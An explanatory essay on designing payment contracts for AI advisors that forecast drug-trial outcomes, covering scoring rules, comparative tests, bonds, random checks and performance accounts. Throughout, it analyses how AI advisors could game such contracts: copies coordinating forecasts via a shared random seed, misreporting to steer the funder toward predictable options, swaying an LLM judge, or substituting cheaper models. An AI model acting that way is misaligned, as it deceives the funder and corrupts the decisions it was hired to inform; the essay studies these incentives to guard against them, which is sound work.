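Suppose that each trial's chance is either 1/4 or 3/4, that one advisor always knows which, and that the other always reports 1/2. The ratio of the informed advisor's product to its rival's grows by a factor of 1.5 when the more likely outcome occurs and halves otherwise. The informed advisor is ahead about 90% of the time after 20 trials and about 97% of the time after 50. In general, an uninformed advisor is unlikely to win unless its forecasts are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods, and in that case the funder loses little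 by picking it.

If neither advisor is informed, the same test will still usually pick one. In an example from *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019), a fair coin decides whether it rains, one forecaster always says 60%, and another always says 10%. Both are wrong, but a comparison should favor the first, who is closer to the true 50%. Under the contract with a bonus of 0.02, that forecaster would earn $3,200 a day on average from its rival's larger error. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) allows a third verdict, "inconclusive". A test that treats both experts alike must reach this verdict when their forecasts always agree.

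*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the calibration test instead. It divides the probabilities into intervals and groups the periods by the pair of forecasts the two advisors made. If one advisor often says 40% when the other says 30%, the success rate in those periods can't match both, so at least one of them fails. An informed advisor passes this cross-calibration test with probability one, whatever its rival does. When an informed advisor is present, an uninformed one fails under all but a topologically small (though not necessarily improbable) set of true processes. The test also needs a lot of data, because ten intervals give 100 possible pairs of forecasts and the funder needs many trials for each pair it wants to check.

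If no advisor is informed, an uninformed one that knows its rivals' strategies can always find a way to pass. Feinberg and Stewart therefore also study a stricter version, in which the intervals do not share endpoints. Two uninformed advisors can't both pass it, except on a topologically small set of outcome series. However, some informed advisors fail it too. For example, suppose the true chance is always slightly below 0.3 and approaches it over time. An advisor that knows this correctly names the interval just below 0.3 every time, but the success rate settles at exactly 0.3, which belongs to the next interval.

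A funder that wants to avoid rejecting informed advisors has less protection against uninformed ones. Barreras and Riascos report that *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) proved that two uninformed experts can each pass a comparative test independently, even if the tester has unlimited data. According to the abstract of a working-paper version of *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, uninformed experts can also jointly manipulate tests that let them make precise predictions.

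| Work | Must one advisor be informed? | If neither is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Barreras and Riascos | No, but each must think its rival might know the truth | Both refuse if they judge by the worst case, but both profit if they can be sure of giving the same forecast |
| Al-Najjar and Weinstein | Yes | The test offers no protection if both choose their forecasts strategically |
| Feinberg and Stewart, main test | Yes, for the result that uninformed advisors fail | One that knows its rival's strategy can pass |
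| Feinberg and Stewart, strict test | No | At most one passes, except on a small set of outcome series |
| Sandroni and Olszewski | No | Both can pass |

The guarantee for Feinberg and Stewart's strict test also holds only if the advisors randomize independently. If they could coordinate their random choices, they "could act as one" and pass together. Human experts would have to conspire to do this, but two copies of an AI model can do it by running with the same random seed.

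### Copies and near-copies

Suppose a funder hires two advisors from different companies without realizing that both companies resell the same model. Both advisors report 0.5, their scores cancel, and each company collects its $200 with no risk. Barreras and Riascos concede that uninformed experts with identical forecasts can always secure a positive payment. The contract deters an uninformed advisor because its rival might have information it lacks, which can't happen when both advisors are the same model.

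The forecasts don't have to match exactly. If one copy reports 0.505 and the other 0.495, their scores differ by 0.02 whatever the trial's outcome. With a bonus of 0.02, the less accurate copy breaks even and the more accurate one receives $400.

Another problem arises if one company controls both advisors. The company receives 2ε in total, whatever they report and whatever happens in the trial, so it has no financial reason to make either forecast accurate, even if it has expertise.

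Models from different developers may also behave almost like copies of each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Set of multiple-choice questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
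| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing models from different companies made their errors only slightly less similar. After controlling for accuracy and the other recorded characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from Writer, companies with no publicly stated connection between these models, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

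In a third experiment, which is closer to probability forecasting than multiple-choice questions are, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with those of human labelers and found that the models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from the humans, since an eccentric human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction. Kim and colleagues also cite Goel and colleagues, who accounted for the probabilities that models gave to each answer and likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These studies used older models than a funder would hire now. If that pattern has held, today's best models probably make more similar mistakes than these did.

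Similar errors weaken the contract in two ways. Uninformed advisors risk less against each other because their forecasts will be close together, and informed advisors can expect to gain less. An advisor that knows the chance is 0.8 expects $2,000 against a rival that reports 0.5, but only $250 against one that reports 0.75.

### Collusion between separate companies

*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) removes the bonus. The principal collects forecasts from a group of experts, matches them at random and pays each the difference between its Brier score and its partner's. Matched experts with the same forecast earn nothing. Random matching also makes it harder for copies to rely on meeting each other. If two of ten experts are copies, they have a 1 in 9 chance of being matched.

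Experts whose beliefs differ can raise the payments they expect by agreeing to misreport, although Edwards claims that no group can. Suppose one of two matched advisors believes the chance is 0.6 and the other believes it is 0.4. If both are honest, each expects to gain 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 at the other's expense. If they agree to report 0.65 and 0.35 instead, each expects 2 × (0.25² − 0.05²) = 0.12. Reporting 1 and 0 raises this to 0.40. Edwards's proof fails because it holds the partner's report fixed, whereas an agreement changes both reports.

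In effect, the advisors use the funder's contract to bet against each other for higher stakes. They can't both be right about the odds, and their combined payment is still zero, but the funder receives two useless forecasts. The deal would be hard to sustain without enforcement. If its partner reports 0 as agreed, the advisor that believes 0.6 expects 0.72 from breaking the agreement and reporting honestly, compared with 0.40 from keeping it. A single owner of both advisors could enforce the deal but has no reason to, since their combined payment never changes. The contract with a bonus has the same weakness, and under it, copies also have the simpler option of giving the same forecast.

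### Choosing the rival and the bonus

A funder can look for AI advisors that differ in what they know. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that coming from different companies is only weak evidence of this, so the funder should test both systems on trials with known results and measure how often they make the same mistakes. Advisors with different evidence are probably more useful than advisors built on different models. For example, one might have access to early-stage results while the other specializes in how patients respond to similar drugs. Disagreement alone is not enough, since a system that answers at random would also disagree with its rival.

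The rival could also be a person or a panel. An AI supplier can't be sure of matching a forecast by specialists who have read the trial's design, and it has reason to think they may have information its model lacks. The funder must keep the panel's forecast secret until the AI advisor has answered, because an advisor that sees a rival's forecast can repeat it and collect the bonus.

A prediction market, where people trade on the outcomes of events, can provide the comparison without a panel. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scores AI agents by how far their Brier scores beat that of the market price at the deadline. Agents submit encrypted forecasts and reveal them later, so they can't copy one another. They can still copy the market, but an agent that does so scores exactly zero. A positive bonus would pay that agent for repeating a public number, so a funder that uses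 a visible benchmark must set the bonus to zero or below.

An informed advisor can accept such a contract for a single trial if it knows it has an advantage over the market. A funder that wants to confirm that advantage from the advisor's record needs far more data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an average advantage of 0.02, which is 0.04 on the scale used here and worth $400 a trial, takes about 350 resolved questions to detect with 80% probability. An advantage half that size takes about four times as many questions.

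Setting the bonus to zero also helps when the rivals are AI models. Identical copies then earn nothing, and an advisor that judges a contract by its worst case refuses it if it thinks its rival might know the truth, however narrow the range of probabilities it considers plausible. But an informed advisor also expects to earn nothing if it expects its rival to be equally informed, so it has no reason to enter if entering has any cost.

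The funder can also charge each advisor 0.02 points. Two copies then lose $200 each. An informed advisor enters only if it expects its forecast to differ from its rival's by more than 0.1, since 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The funder will attract fewer advisors and will rarely get two informed ones that agree, so it loses the reassurance of a second opinion.

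## Paying for advice that determines what is observed

Every contract so far assumes that the trial runs regardless of the advisor's answer. But a funder choosing which trials to fund will usually run only those the advisor favors, so it never learns whether a rejected trial would have succeeded. An uninformed advisor can then escape any test by rejecting everything. An informed advisor can also gain by misreporting, even under a proper scoring rule.

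### Rejecting everything

Suppose the funder runs a trial only if the advisor puts its chance of success at 0.5 or more. If the trial runs, the advisor receives 0.4 points plus its Brier score. If not, it receives nothing. When every trial ran, this contract deterred a cautious uninformed advisor because its safest report, 0.5, lost 0.10 points. Under the new rule, the same advisor can report 0.1 for every drug. No trial runs and it earns zero, so it has no reason to refuse the contract. If half of the trials would have succeeded, half of its rejections are mistakes, and nobody discovers them because the trials never run.

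An informed advisor that rejects a drug with a 0.1 chance of success also earns zero, although it has saved the funder from a bad trial. The funder may want to reward this advice, but without a trial result it can pay only for the report, which an uninformed advisor can copy. If the funder paid $1,000 for each rejection, either advisor could earn it.

The contract also gives informed advisors a reason to understate the chance. An advisor that knows the chance is 0.6 expects 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.08 points from reporting it truthfully, a loss of $800. If it reports 0.4, the trial stops and it loses nothing. Informed advisors will understate in this way whenever the chance is between 0.5 and about 0.72. With a payment of $1,000 per rejection, the upper end of that range rises to about 0.82.

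### Steering toward the predictable option

Choosing between two trials creates another opportunity. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example that fits a funder with money for one of two drugs. Drug A has a 0.5 chance of success and drug B a 0.25 chance, and the funder picks whichever gets the higher forecast. If the advisor is honest, the funder picks A and the advisor's expected Brier score is −0.25. If the advisor reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the funder picks B and the expected score rises to

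−0.25 × 0.75² − 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ −0.19.

Boeken and colleagues use a Brier score half the size of the one used here, so on this scale the lie raises the score from −0.50 to −0.375, a gain of $1,250. The lie also halves the funder's chance of a successful trial. The funder can't detect the lie from the advisor's record, because the advisor's forecast for the drug that was tested was exactly right.

Paying for improvement on an earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An advisor knows that solar's chance is really 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind. If the advisor reports this truthfully, the company picks wind, and the advisor earns nothing because it hasn't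 improved the wind forecast. If it also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the advisor expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

Competition between advisors can remove this incentive if they are equally well informed. In one scheme in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the principal averages two advisors' forecasts for each option, picks the option with the best average, and pays each advisor their own score minus the other's. If both know the true chances and one reports them, the other cannot expect to gain under any option, because a more predictable option raises both scores equally. But an informed advisor with an uninformed rival could profit by steering the principal toward the option the rival forecasts worst, as in the solar example.

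### Running some rejected trials at random

If the principal can never try an option, no payment can encourage accurate forecasts about it. Two advisors that disagree only about that option expect the same payment for the same report, so the contract cannot make each of them prefer its own forecast. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that strict honesty about every option requires the principal to try each one with positive probability. They then divide the score by the probability of trying the option that was chosen.

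For a single trial, the scheme works as follows:

1. The funder announces that it will run every trial the advisor rates at 0.5 or more, and 5% of the others.
2. The advisor reports, and a lottery decides whether a rejected trial runs.
3. If a rejected trial runs, the funder multiplies the advisor's Brier score by 20. For a favored trial, the score counts once.
4. The advisor receives the fixed fee of 0.4 in every case.

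Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, each report has the same expected payment as if the trial always ran. The table shows what happens to an advisor that reports 0.1.

| Rejected trial | Payment | Probability if the true chance is 0.1 | Probability if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not run | $4,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Runs and fails | $0 | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Runs and succeeds | −$320,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Average payment | | $2,200 | −$4,200 |

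With two drugs, the funder could test the favored one with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, then divide the score by the probability of testing the drug that was chosen. In the example of drugs A and B, honest reports then score −0.875 on average. Reporting 0.2 for A lowers the average to −1.055, so the lie that gained the advisor $1,250 now costs it $1,800.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are unlikely to be graded, unless every question has some chance of being graded and the less likely ones are worth more points.

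For screening advisors, random checks only make the contracts of the earlier sections usable again, with the same limits. With the fee of 0.4, the contract relies on a penalty to deter an advisor from rejecting every drug, but such an advisor would face that penalty only about once in 40 trials. An informed advisor must also accept a 1-in-200 risk of losing $320,000 in return for an average gain of $2,200. A supplier that can lose no more than $50,000 would expect to gain $2,550 per trial by rejecting everything, a problem the next section discusses. Checking a quarter of rejected trials would cut the largest penalty in the table to about $61,000.

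More frequent checks cost the funder more. Suppose a trial costs $500,000 and success is worth $1 million to the funder. Testing a drug with a 0.1 chance of success then loses $400,000 on average. If 100 such drugs are rejected, checking 5% of them loses an average of $2 million, and checking 25% loses $10 million. Patients also have to enroll in trials that the funder expects to fail. Once the funder has the advice, it is tempted to skip the checks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a principal's promise to take an action it now thinks is bad may not be credible. A third party could run the lottery, but the funder would still have to pay for the trials.

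The funder also has to know the probability of each check. Rejected trials that another sponsor later ran wouldn't meet this requirement, because the funder wouldn't know how likely each one was to get a sponsor, and sponsors probably pick the promising ones.

The idea has been used despite these obstacles. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same scaling to score software agents that learn from the results. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues selected studies to repeat using a market of this general kind, in which forecasts guide a choice.

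Boeken and colleagues propose another remedy for steering, which subtracts from the advisor's score an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was. An accurate forecast then has the same expected score for drug A as for drug B, so the advisor neither gains nor loses by steering the funder to B. The estimate needs at least two results for each option the funder tries, and the method cannot catch an advisor that rejects everything.

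### Letting a model judge the rejected trials

It would be much cheaper to ask a language model to judge whether each rejected trial would have succeeded, and to pay the advisor according to the verdict. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyzes the danger that the advisor's report will influence the judge. The report should affect only the funder's decision, but a persuasive case against a drug could also affect the verdict that determines the advisor's pay.

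Della Penna measures this influence by ε, the most that a report can shift the probability of any verdict or set of verdicts. If the verdict can change the payment by at most L, the advantage of honest advice shrinks by up to 2Lε. For example, with $10,000 at stake and an influence of 5%, the advantage may shrink by up to $1,000. Larger payments don't help, because they increase the benefit of swaying the judge in the same proportion. The funder can reduce the influence by hiding the advisor's report from the judge or by using an independent reference in a random share of cases. But even a judge that the advisor cannot influence may know too little about the drug to give a useful verdict.

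### Paying with a share of the result

The funder could ask for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every option. Chen and colleagues suggest paying a single expert a percentage of the profit, which gives the expert a reason to recommend the best option even without random checks.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out which payment rules have this property. In their model, the expert recommends an option and predicts its result, and the principal always follows the recommendation. They prove that a rule that never encourages a bad recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended option's expected value to the principal. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would favor predictable options. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad option has only one possible outcome. A version of the Brier score that pays 1 for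 a perfect forecast would pay an honest expert 1 for recommending the bad option and 0.1 for recommending the best.

Their characterization is that a rule is proper if and only if it gives or sells the expert shares in the principal's result. The number of shares cannot be negative, the price of each further share cannot fall as the expert buys more, and prices cannot depend on the option recommended. If the principal has no private evidence of its own, the rule takes the form

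s(m, y) = f(m)(y − m) + F(m),

where m is the expected value the expert reports, y is the value the principal actually obtains, F is a convex function and f(m) ≥ 0 is its slope at m. The expert holds f(m) shares.

Suppose the recommended option is worth v on average and the expert reports m. The expert then expects f(m)(v − m) + F(m), which is the height at v of the line that touches F at m. A convex function lies on or above all such lines, so the expert can expect at most F(v), which it gets by reporting m = v. Since F never slopes downward, the expert also wants v as high as possible.

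The simplest example is F(m) = m²/2, which gives a payment of m·y − m²/2, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An advisor that recommends drug A and reports m = 0.5 earns 0.125 points on average, or $1,250. If it recommends drug B, it earns at most $312.50 on average.

Shares must be non-negative because an expert that could profit from the project's failure would recommend bad options. For a trial that simply succeeds or fails, the funder loses little by learning only the expected value, because that reveals the probability of success. But the funder could not also strictly reward an honest forecast of side effects that it doesn't count in the value. Boeken and colleagues show a way around this if the principal knows that its options always differ in expected value by more than some minimum. The principal can then add a forecasting score small enough that the advisor wouldn't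 give up the better option to improve it.

### What a share does for screening

Oesterheld and Conitzer do not let the expert refuse the contract, so their theorem does not settle whether a contract can screen out uninformed advisors. Suppose a trial again costs $500,000 and success is worth $1 million, so the funder gains $500,000 if the trial succeeds and loses $500,000 if it fails. The chance of success is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. The funder follows the advisor's recommendation on whether to run the trial and gives it 2% of the gain or loss, so the advisor gains $10,000 if the trial succeeds and loses $10,000 if it fails.

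| Terms | Uninformed advisor | Expert that signs before learning the chance | Expert that knows it is 3/4 | Expert that knows it is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of gains only | $5,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| 2% of gains and losses | $0 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 2% of gains and losses, with a $1,000 entry charge | −$1,000 | $1,500 | $4,000 | −$1,000 |

If the advisor shares only the gains, it does best by recommending every trial. An uninformed advisor then earns as much as an expert, and the expert has no reason to use what it knows. If the advisor also shares the losses, an expert does best by recommending only the trials it expects to be profitable, but an uninformed advisor can still accept the contract and reject every trial at no risk. If the average chance of success were 0.6, the uninformed advisor could instead recommend every trial and collect $2,000 on average from results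 the funder would have had without its advice.

The entry charge screens out this uninformed advisor, and the most anyone can lose is $11,000. But it also deters an expert that already knows the trial is bad. The charge therefore works best if the advisor signs before seeing the details of the trial and cannot withdraw afterwards. An advisor with an unfounded belief that the chance is 0.8 would still accept, and the funder would then follow its recommendation.

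A related weakness, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, is that under a strictly proper rule that works for any information, an expert still expects to earn money if its evidence turns out to be of no value to the principal. The only solution they see is setting each expert's share or fee according to how much its information is worth before anyone has seen it, which could mean paying some experts nothing. This requires the principal to know who is informed. The share must also cover the expert's costs, which the principal may never learn. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, they look for the payment scheme that minimizes the worst-case gap between what a principal without this knowledge achieves and what it could have achieved with full information.

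### Advisors with an interest in the decision

So far, the advisor has cared only about its payment from the funder. But an AI supplier may also sell software for running trials, and so earn more when the funder approves a trial.

Suppose the size of a grant is proportional to the reported probability, and the supplier would earn $4,000 from a full grant. If it is also paid $10,000 per Brier point for accuracy, it does best to exaggerate by 4,000/(4 × 10,000) = 0.1, reporting 0.6 when it believes 0.5. Doubling the payment for accuracy halves the exaggeration. More generally, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no finite budget can rule out manipulation if the decision responds to beliefs at all, and that the distortion can be at least proportional to the outside interest divided by the budget. They reduce the distortion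 by concentrating payments where the decision is most sensitive to the reports, and by averaging over more advisors.

If the funder knows the supplier's interest exactly, it can compensate the supplier for decisions the supplier dislikes, as *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) studies the case where the interest is private. In its model, a principal chooses whether to act, and an expert privately knows its belief p that conditions are good and its stake θ, the benefit it gets if the principal acts. Everyone later sees whether conditions were good, even if the principal did not act. This assumption suits a forecast of market demand better than a forecast of the result of a trial that may never run.

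Cowgill's main negative result concerns contracts in which the advisor reports only a belief. If two different stakes, however close, are each compatible with every belief, such a contract can make honesty optimal only if the decision does not depend on the report.

This is because the payments do not depend on the stake. If two experts with the same belief but different stakes both report honestly, then as their belief changes, each one's expected payoff must change at a rate set by the gap between the payments in good and bad conditions. That gap is the same for both experts, so the difference between their expected payoffs is constant. This difference also equals the gap between their stakes times the probability that the principal acts, so that probability cannot vary with the belief.

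A contract that depends on both the manager's belief and the manager's stake can do better. In Cowgill's example, a firm gains 1 from expanding if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low. The manager believes demand will be high with probability p and has a private stake in expansion worth θ, between 0 and 1. The firm expands if θ + p is at least 1, and the manager pays 1 if demand then turns out to be low. The manager's expected payoff from expansion is θ − (1 − p), so the manager wants the firm to expand exactly when the contract requires it. If stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every level of belief, no other contract earns the firm more.

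This contract needs no payment when the firm does not expand, so it works even if demand is never observed in that case. Cowgill shows that, more generally, if the principal might decline to act whatever its belief, such a contract requires the minimum stake at which the principal acts to be a concave function of that belief. A straight line such as 1 − p counts as concave.

The contract reveals whether the manager's stake and belief together justify expansion, but not whether the belief rests on any knowledge. A manager with no information, a belief of 0.5 and a stake of 0.8 expects to gain 0.3 and accepts. The manager's payment still protects the firm, because it covers the firm's whole loss when demand is low. To get the same protection, the funder would have to charge the supplier $500,000 whenever a trial the supplier had backed failed. Cowgill notes that he places no limit on liability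 and that one could change the best contract.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the result of a trial that does run. If doctors hear that an AI advisor predicts a drug will fail, they may enroll fewer patients, which may cause the trial to fail. Boeken and colleagues give the opposite example, in which a forecast of many Covid-19 infections leads a government to impose distancing, which prevents them. In their simplified version, any forecast above 0.5 triggers the policy and prevents the infections. Otherwise the infections occur, so no forecast can be correct.

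They recommend asking for two conditional forecasts, one with distancing and one without. These can be correct as long as the forecast affects infections only through the policy. The funder could similarly ask for the chance of success if enrollment reaches its target, or keep the forecast secret until the results are in. But only one condition will occur, so conditional forecasts bring back the problem of the rejected trial. An advisor that can influence which condition occurs may again prefer the one that is easier to predict.

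## Writing terms with an AI supplier that cannot be fined without limit

The contract with random checks on rejected trials depended on a penalty of $320,000. If the supplier can lose at most $50,000, the funder can keep every penalty within this cap by lowering the stakes from $10,000 to $1,260 a Brier point. The worst possible report, a forecast of zero for a drug that then succeeds, would cost the supplier just under $50,000. But an advisor that knows a drug has a 0.1 chance of success would expect only $277 for reporting that chance, down from $2,200. The funder could instead keep the original stakes and check a little over 37% of rejected trials, though it would then run many more trials it expects to fail.

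### How large a bond must be

A bond is money the supplier hands over in advance and gets back unless it fails. Suppose the funder offers $100,000 to a supplier whose system passes a test, and an uninformed system passes 30% of the time. Without a bond, an uninformed supplier expects $30,000. With a bond of B, it expects

0.3 × $100,000 − 0.7 × B,

which is negative once B is above about $42,900. A supplier whose system passes 80% of the time still expects to gain about $71,400. It would accept any bond up to $400,000, so the funder has plenty of room to ask for more than the minimum.

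In general, the bond must exceed the prize multiplied by q/(1 − q), where q is the uninformed system's chance of passing. This restates the earlier rule for entry fees, since a bond works like a fee that the funder returns along with the prize.

| Chance that an uninformed system passes | Bond needed for a $100,000 prize | Largest prize that a $50,000 bond can support |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% (at least 14 of 20 trials right, by guessing) | $6,100 | $817,000 |
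| 30% | $42,900 | $117,000 |
| 50% (one trial, by guessing) | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 80% | $400,000 | $12,500 |

When the cap on fines is low, a harder test is often a better remedy than a larger bond. If the pass mark on 20 trials is 12, a guesser passes 25% of the time and the funder needs a bond of $33,600. Raising the mark to 14 cuts the bond to $6,100, but a system with 70% accuracy then passes 61% of the time instead of 89%.

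The cap also limits how much the supplier can afford to spend on becoming informed. Suppose an informed system passes with probability s and an uninformed one with probability q. Under a contract that deters the uninformed, an informed supplier can expect to earn at most the bond multiplied by (s − q)/q. With a $50,000 bond and pass rates of 80% and 30%, this comes to about $83,000. A supplier that had to run a $200,000 pilot study to reach 80% would need to post a bond of at least $120,000 to recover its costs.

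The funder shouldn't hold the bond if it also decides whether the supplier has passed, because it would profit from a failing grade. A third party can hold the money and release it according to the published trial result. Even a good supplier loses money while the bond is held. If the result takes three years and the supplier could have earned 8% a year elsewhere, a $42,900 bond costs it about $11,100 in lost returns.

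An overconfident supplier may post the $42,900 bond anyway, just as it may pay an entry fee. Raising the bond to $150,000 would deter any supplier that puts its chance of passing below 60%, while one that passes 80% of the time would still expect to earn $50,000.

### Imitating skill by accepting rare losses

In the bond calculation, the funder knew how often an uninformed system would pass, but sometimes the supplier can choose that rate. Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young studied this problem in hedge funds, lightly regulated investment pools whose managers typically charge 2% of the money they manage each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark.

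In *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), a manager called Oz has no investment skill but raises $100 million from investors. He picks an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He then sells 111 contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if the event happens. At a fair price of $100,000 each, the sales bring in $11.1 million. He puts this and the investors' money into safe government bills, so he has enough to pay the buyers if the event happens.

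The event has a one in ten chance of happening. If it does, the investors lose everything but the interest, and otherwise the fund gains 1/9 on top of the interest. On average, the investors earn exactly what the government bills would have paid. But Oz has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through five years without a crash, in which case his record looks like that of a manager who beats the market by 11% a year. Foster and Young put his expected fees over the five years at more than $19 million.

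Their theorem generalizes the trick. If a skilled manager reliably multiplies the investors' money by x, relative to the benchmark, an unskilled manager who sells the right contracts can produce the same record with probability 1/x. Beating the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years means x = 1.34, so the imitator succeeds 74% of the time and collects at least 74% of the skilled manager's fees on average. Since the skilled manager also earns investors 1.34 times as much, the imitator charges at least as much relative to the returns delivered. This holds for any fee schedule in which the manager never has to pay. Daily instead of yearly reporting doesn't help, because the imitator can match each day's smaller gain with a correspondingly higher probability.

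Foster and Young then add penalties. Suppose each manager must put $10 million in escrow and loses it if the fund crashes. In a single year, Oz loses $1 million on average, so he stays away if the fee for a good year is below $1.11 million. But a skilled manager who can gain 1/9 for certain could have made $1.11 million by investing the escrow money, so he also stays away if the fee is below that amount. Any penalty large enough to deter unskilled managers who care only about their average earnings therefore deters skilled ones too.

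Requiring a manager to own part of the fund doesn't help either. He can cancel out that stake with trades elsewhere, and even if he can't, the ratio of what the imitator ends up with to what the skilled manager ends up with stays the same. In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young also consider postponing bonuses and taking them back after losses. They conclude that no payment scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on past returns alone, and that investors need to see the managers' positions and strategies.

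An AI supplier usually can't sell options on its own forecasts, but it can have a record in which mistakes are rare and very harmful. Suppose the funder also asks whether each trial will run into a serious safety problem, and 1% of trials do. An advisor that always answers "no" has a 61% chance of getting through 50 trials without a mistake, about the same as Oz's chance of lasting five years. If it receives $1,000 per answer, the penalty for missing a problem has to be above $100,000 to make always answering "no" unprofitable on average. If the penalty is capped at $50,000, the advisor still makes an average of $500 per trial, and the funder would have to cut the fee below $500 to remove that profit.

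The argument against penalties is weaker here than for hedge funds, because it depends on a skilled manager being able to earn exceptional returns on the money in escrow. A supplier that is good at predicting drug safety mostly gives up ordinary interest on that money, so a penalty hurts it much less than it hurts an impostor. The exception is a supplier that could trade drug company shares using its forecasts, since it would compare the funder's contract with what the same money and knowledge could earn on the stock market.

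### Keeping an account instead of collecting a fine

When a principal has many trials, it can deduct a penalty from later payments. The economist Sylvain Chassang's calibrated incentive contracts use this idea. The principal starts from a contract it would like to use but can't, because the agent would sometimes have to pay. It then adjusts the agent's rewards over time so that their total stays close to what that contract would have paid.

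A simplified example uses the contract that shares 2% of gains and losses, under which the advisor receives $10,000 when a trial it recommended succeeds and owes $10,000 when one fails. If the advisor has no money to pay what it owes, the funder can keep a running balance, adding $10,000 for each success and subtracting $10,000 for each failure, and pay the advisor only when the balance reaches a new high. After a failure, the next success only restores the balance, so the advisor earns nothing for it.

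As before, each trial's chance of success is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. The uninformed advisor recommends every trial. The expert recommends only the good ones, except under the gains-only terms, where it recommends them all.

| Average payment per trial | Gains only | Account, over 100 trials | Account, over 10,000 trials | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed advisor | $5,000 | $750 | $79 | $0 |
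| Expert | $5,000 | $2,550 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

The uninformed advisor profits from early lucky runs, but its average payment falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials. The expert earns almost as much as it would under the full contract.

Investment funds use a similar arrangement, called a high-water mark. It has a drawback for an expert that starts with bad luck, because the expert must then work through a long series of trials for nothing and may give up. Chassang's contracts also vary how much of the principal's money the agent manages, reducing it after poor results and increasing it after good ones. The guarantee is that, over N periods, the principal's average gain is at least

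(1 − η) × r₀ − m/√N,

where r₀ is its average gain under the unaffordable contract, η is a margin the principal chooses, and m is a constant that does not depend on the process behind the results. The principal pays for this with a larger share. If the original share is α₀, the agent must be offered α₀ + η(1 − α₀). To be sure of 90% of what a 2% share would have brought in, apart from the last term, the funder would have to offer 11.8%.

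The constant m grows with the amount that can be gained or lost in a single period. A funder with 20 trials, or one exposed to a rare disaster, may therefore get very little from the guarantee.

An account alone doesn't keep uninformed advisors out, because they still expect to earn something. Over 100 trials, the uninformed advisor in the table expects to earn about $75,000 and the expert about $255,000. An entry charge of $80,000 would deter the uninformed advisor and leave the expert with about $175,000, but the supplier would need $80,000 at the start.

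The funder also has to stop the supplier from abandoning a bad account. Foster and Young note that after a crash, Oz can open a new fund under another name. An uninformed supplier that could do this after each failure would again earn $5,000 a trial. Renaming an AI model is much easier than founding a hedge fund, so the account should belong to the company and its owners, whatever the product is called. In an updated version of *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2008) found that high-water marks do not separate skilled from unskilled managers either.

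### A cheap check before an expensive one

A competent supplier may still have reason to substitute a cheaper model. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* uses data from a benchmark of 500 software bugs, in which GPT-5 fixed 65% and GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% at about one-eighth of the cost.

The paper assumes that the supplier never pays a fine, so the only incentive is the prospect of a larger payment. The user first makes a check that costs little or nothing. Depending on the result, the user may pay for a second, more accurate check. The contract sets the supplier's payment for each combination of results. The user announces all of this in advance, and the supplier then chooses the model that earns it the most after costs.

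The main experiment uses 805 questions and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The free check tests whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. The expensive check compares the answer with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and costs $0.30 at human annotators' rates. The experiment assumes that an answer that beats the reference is worth $2 to the user.

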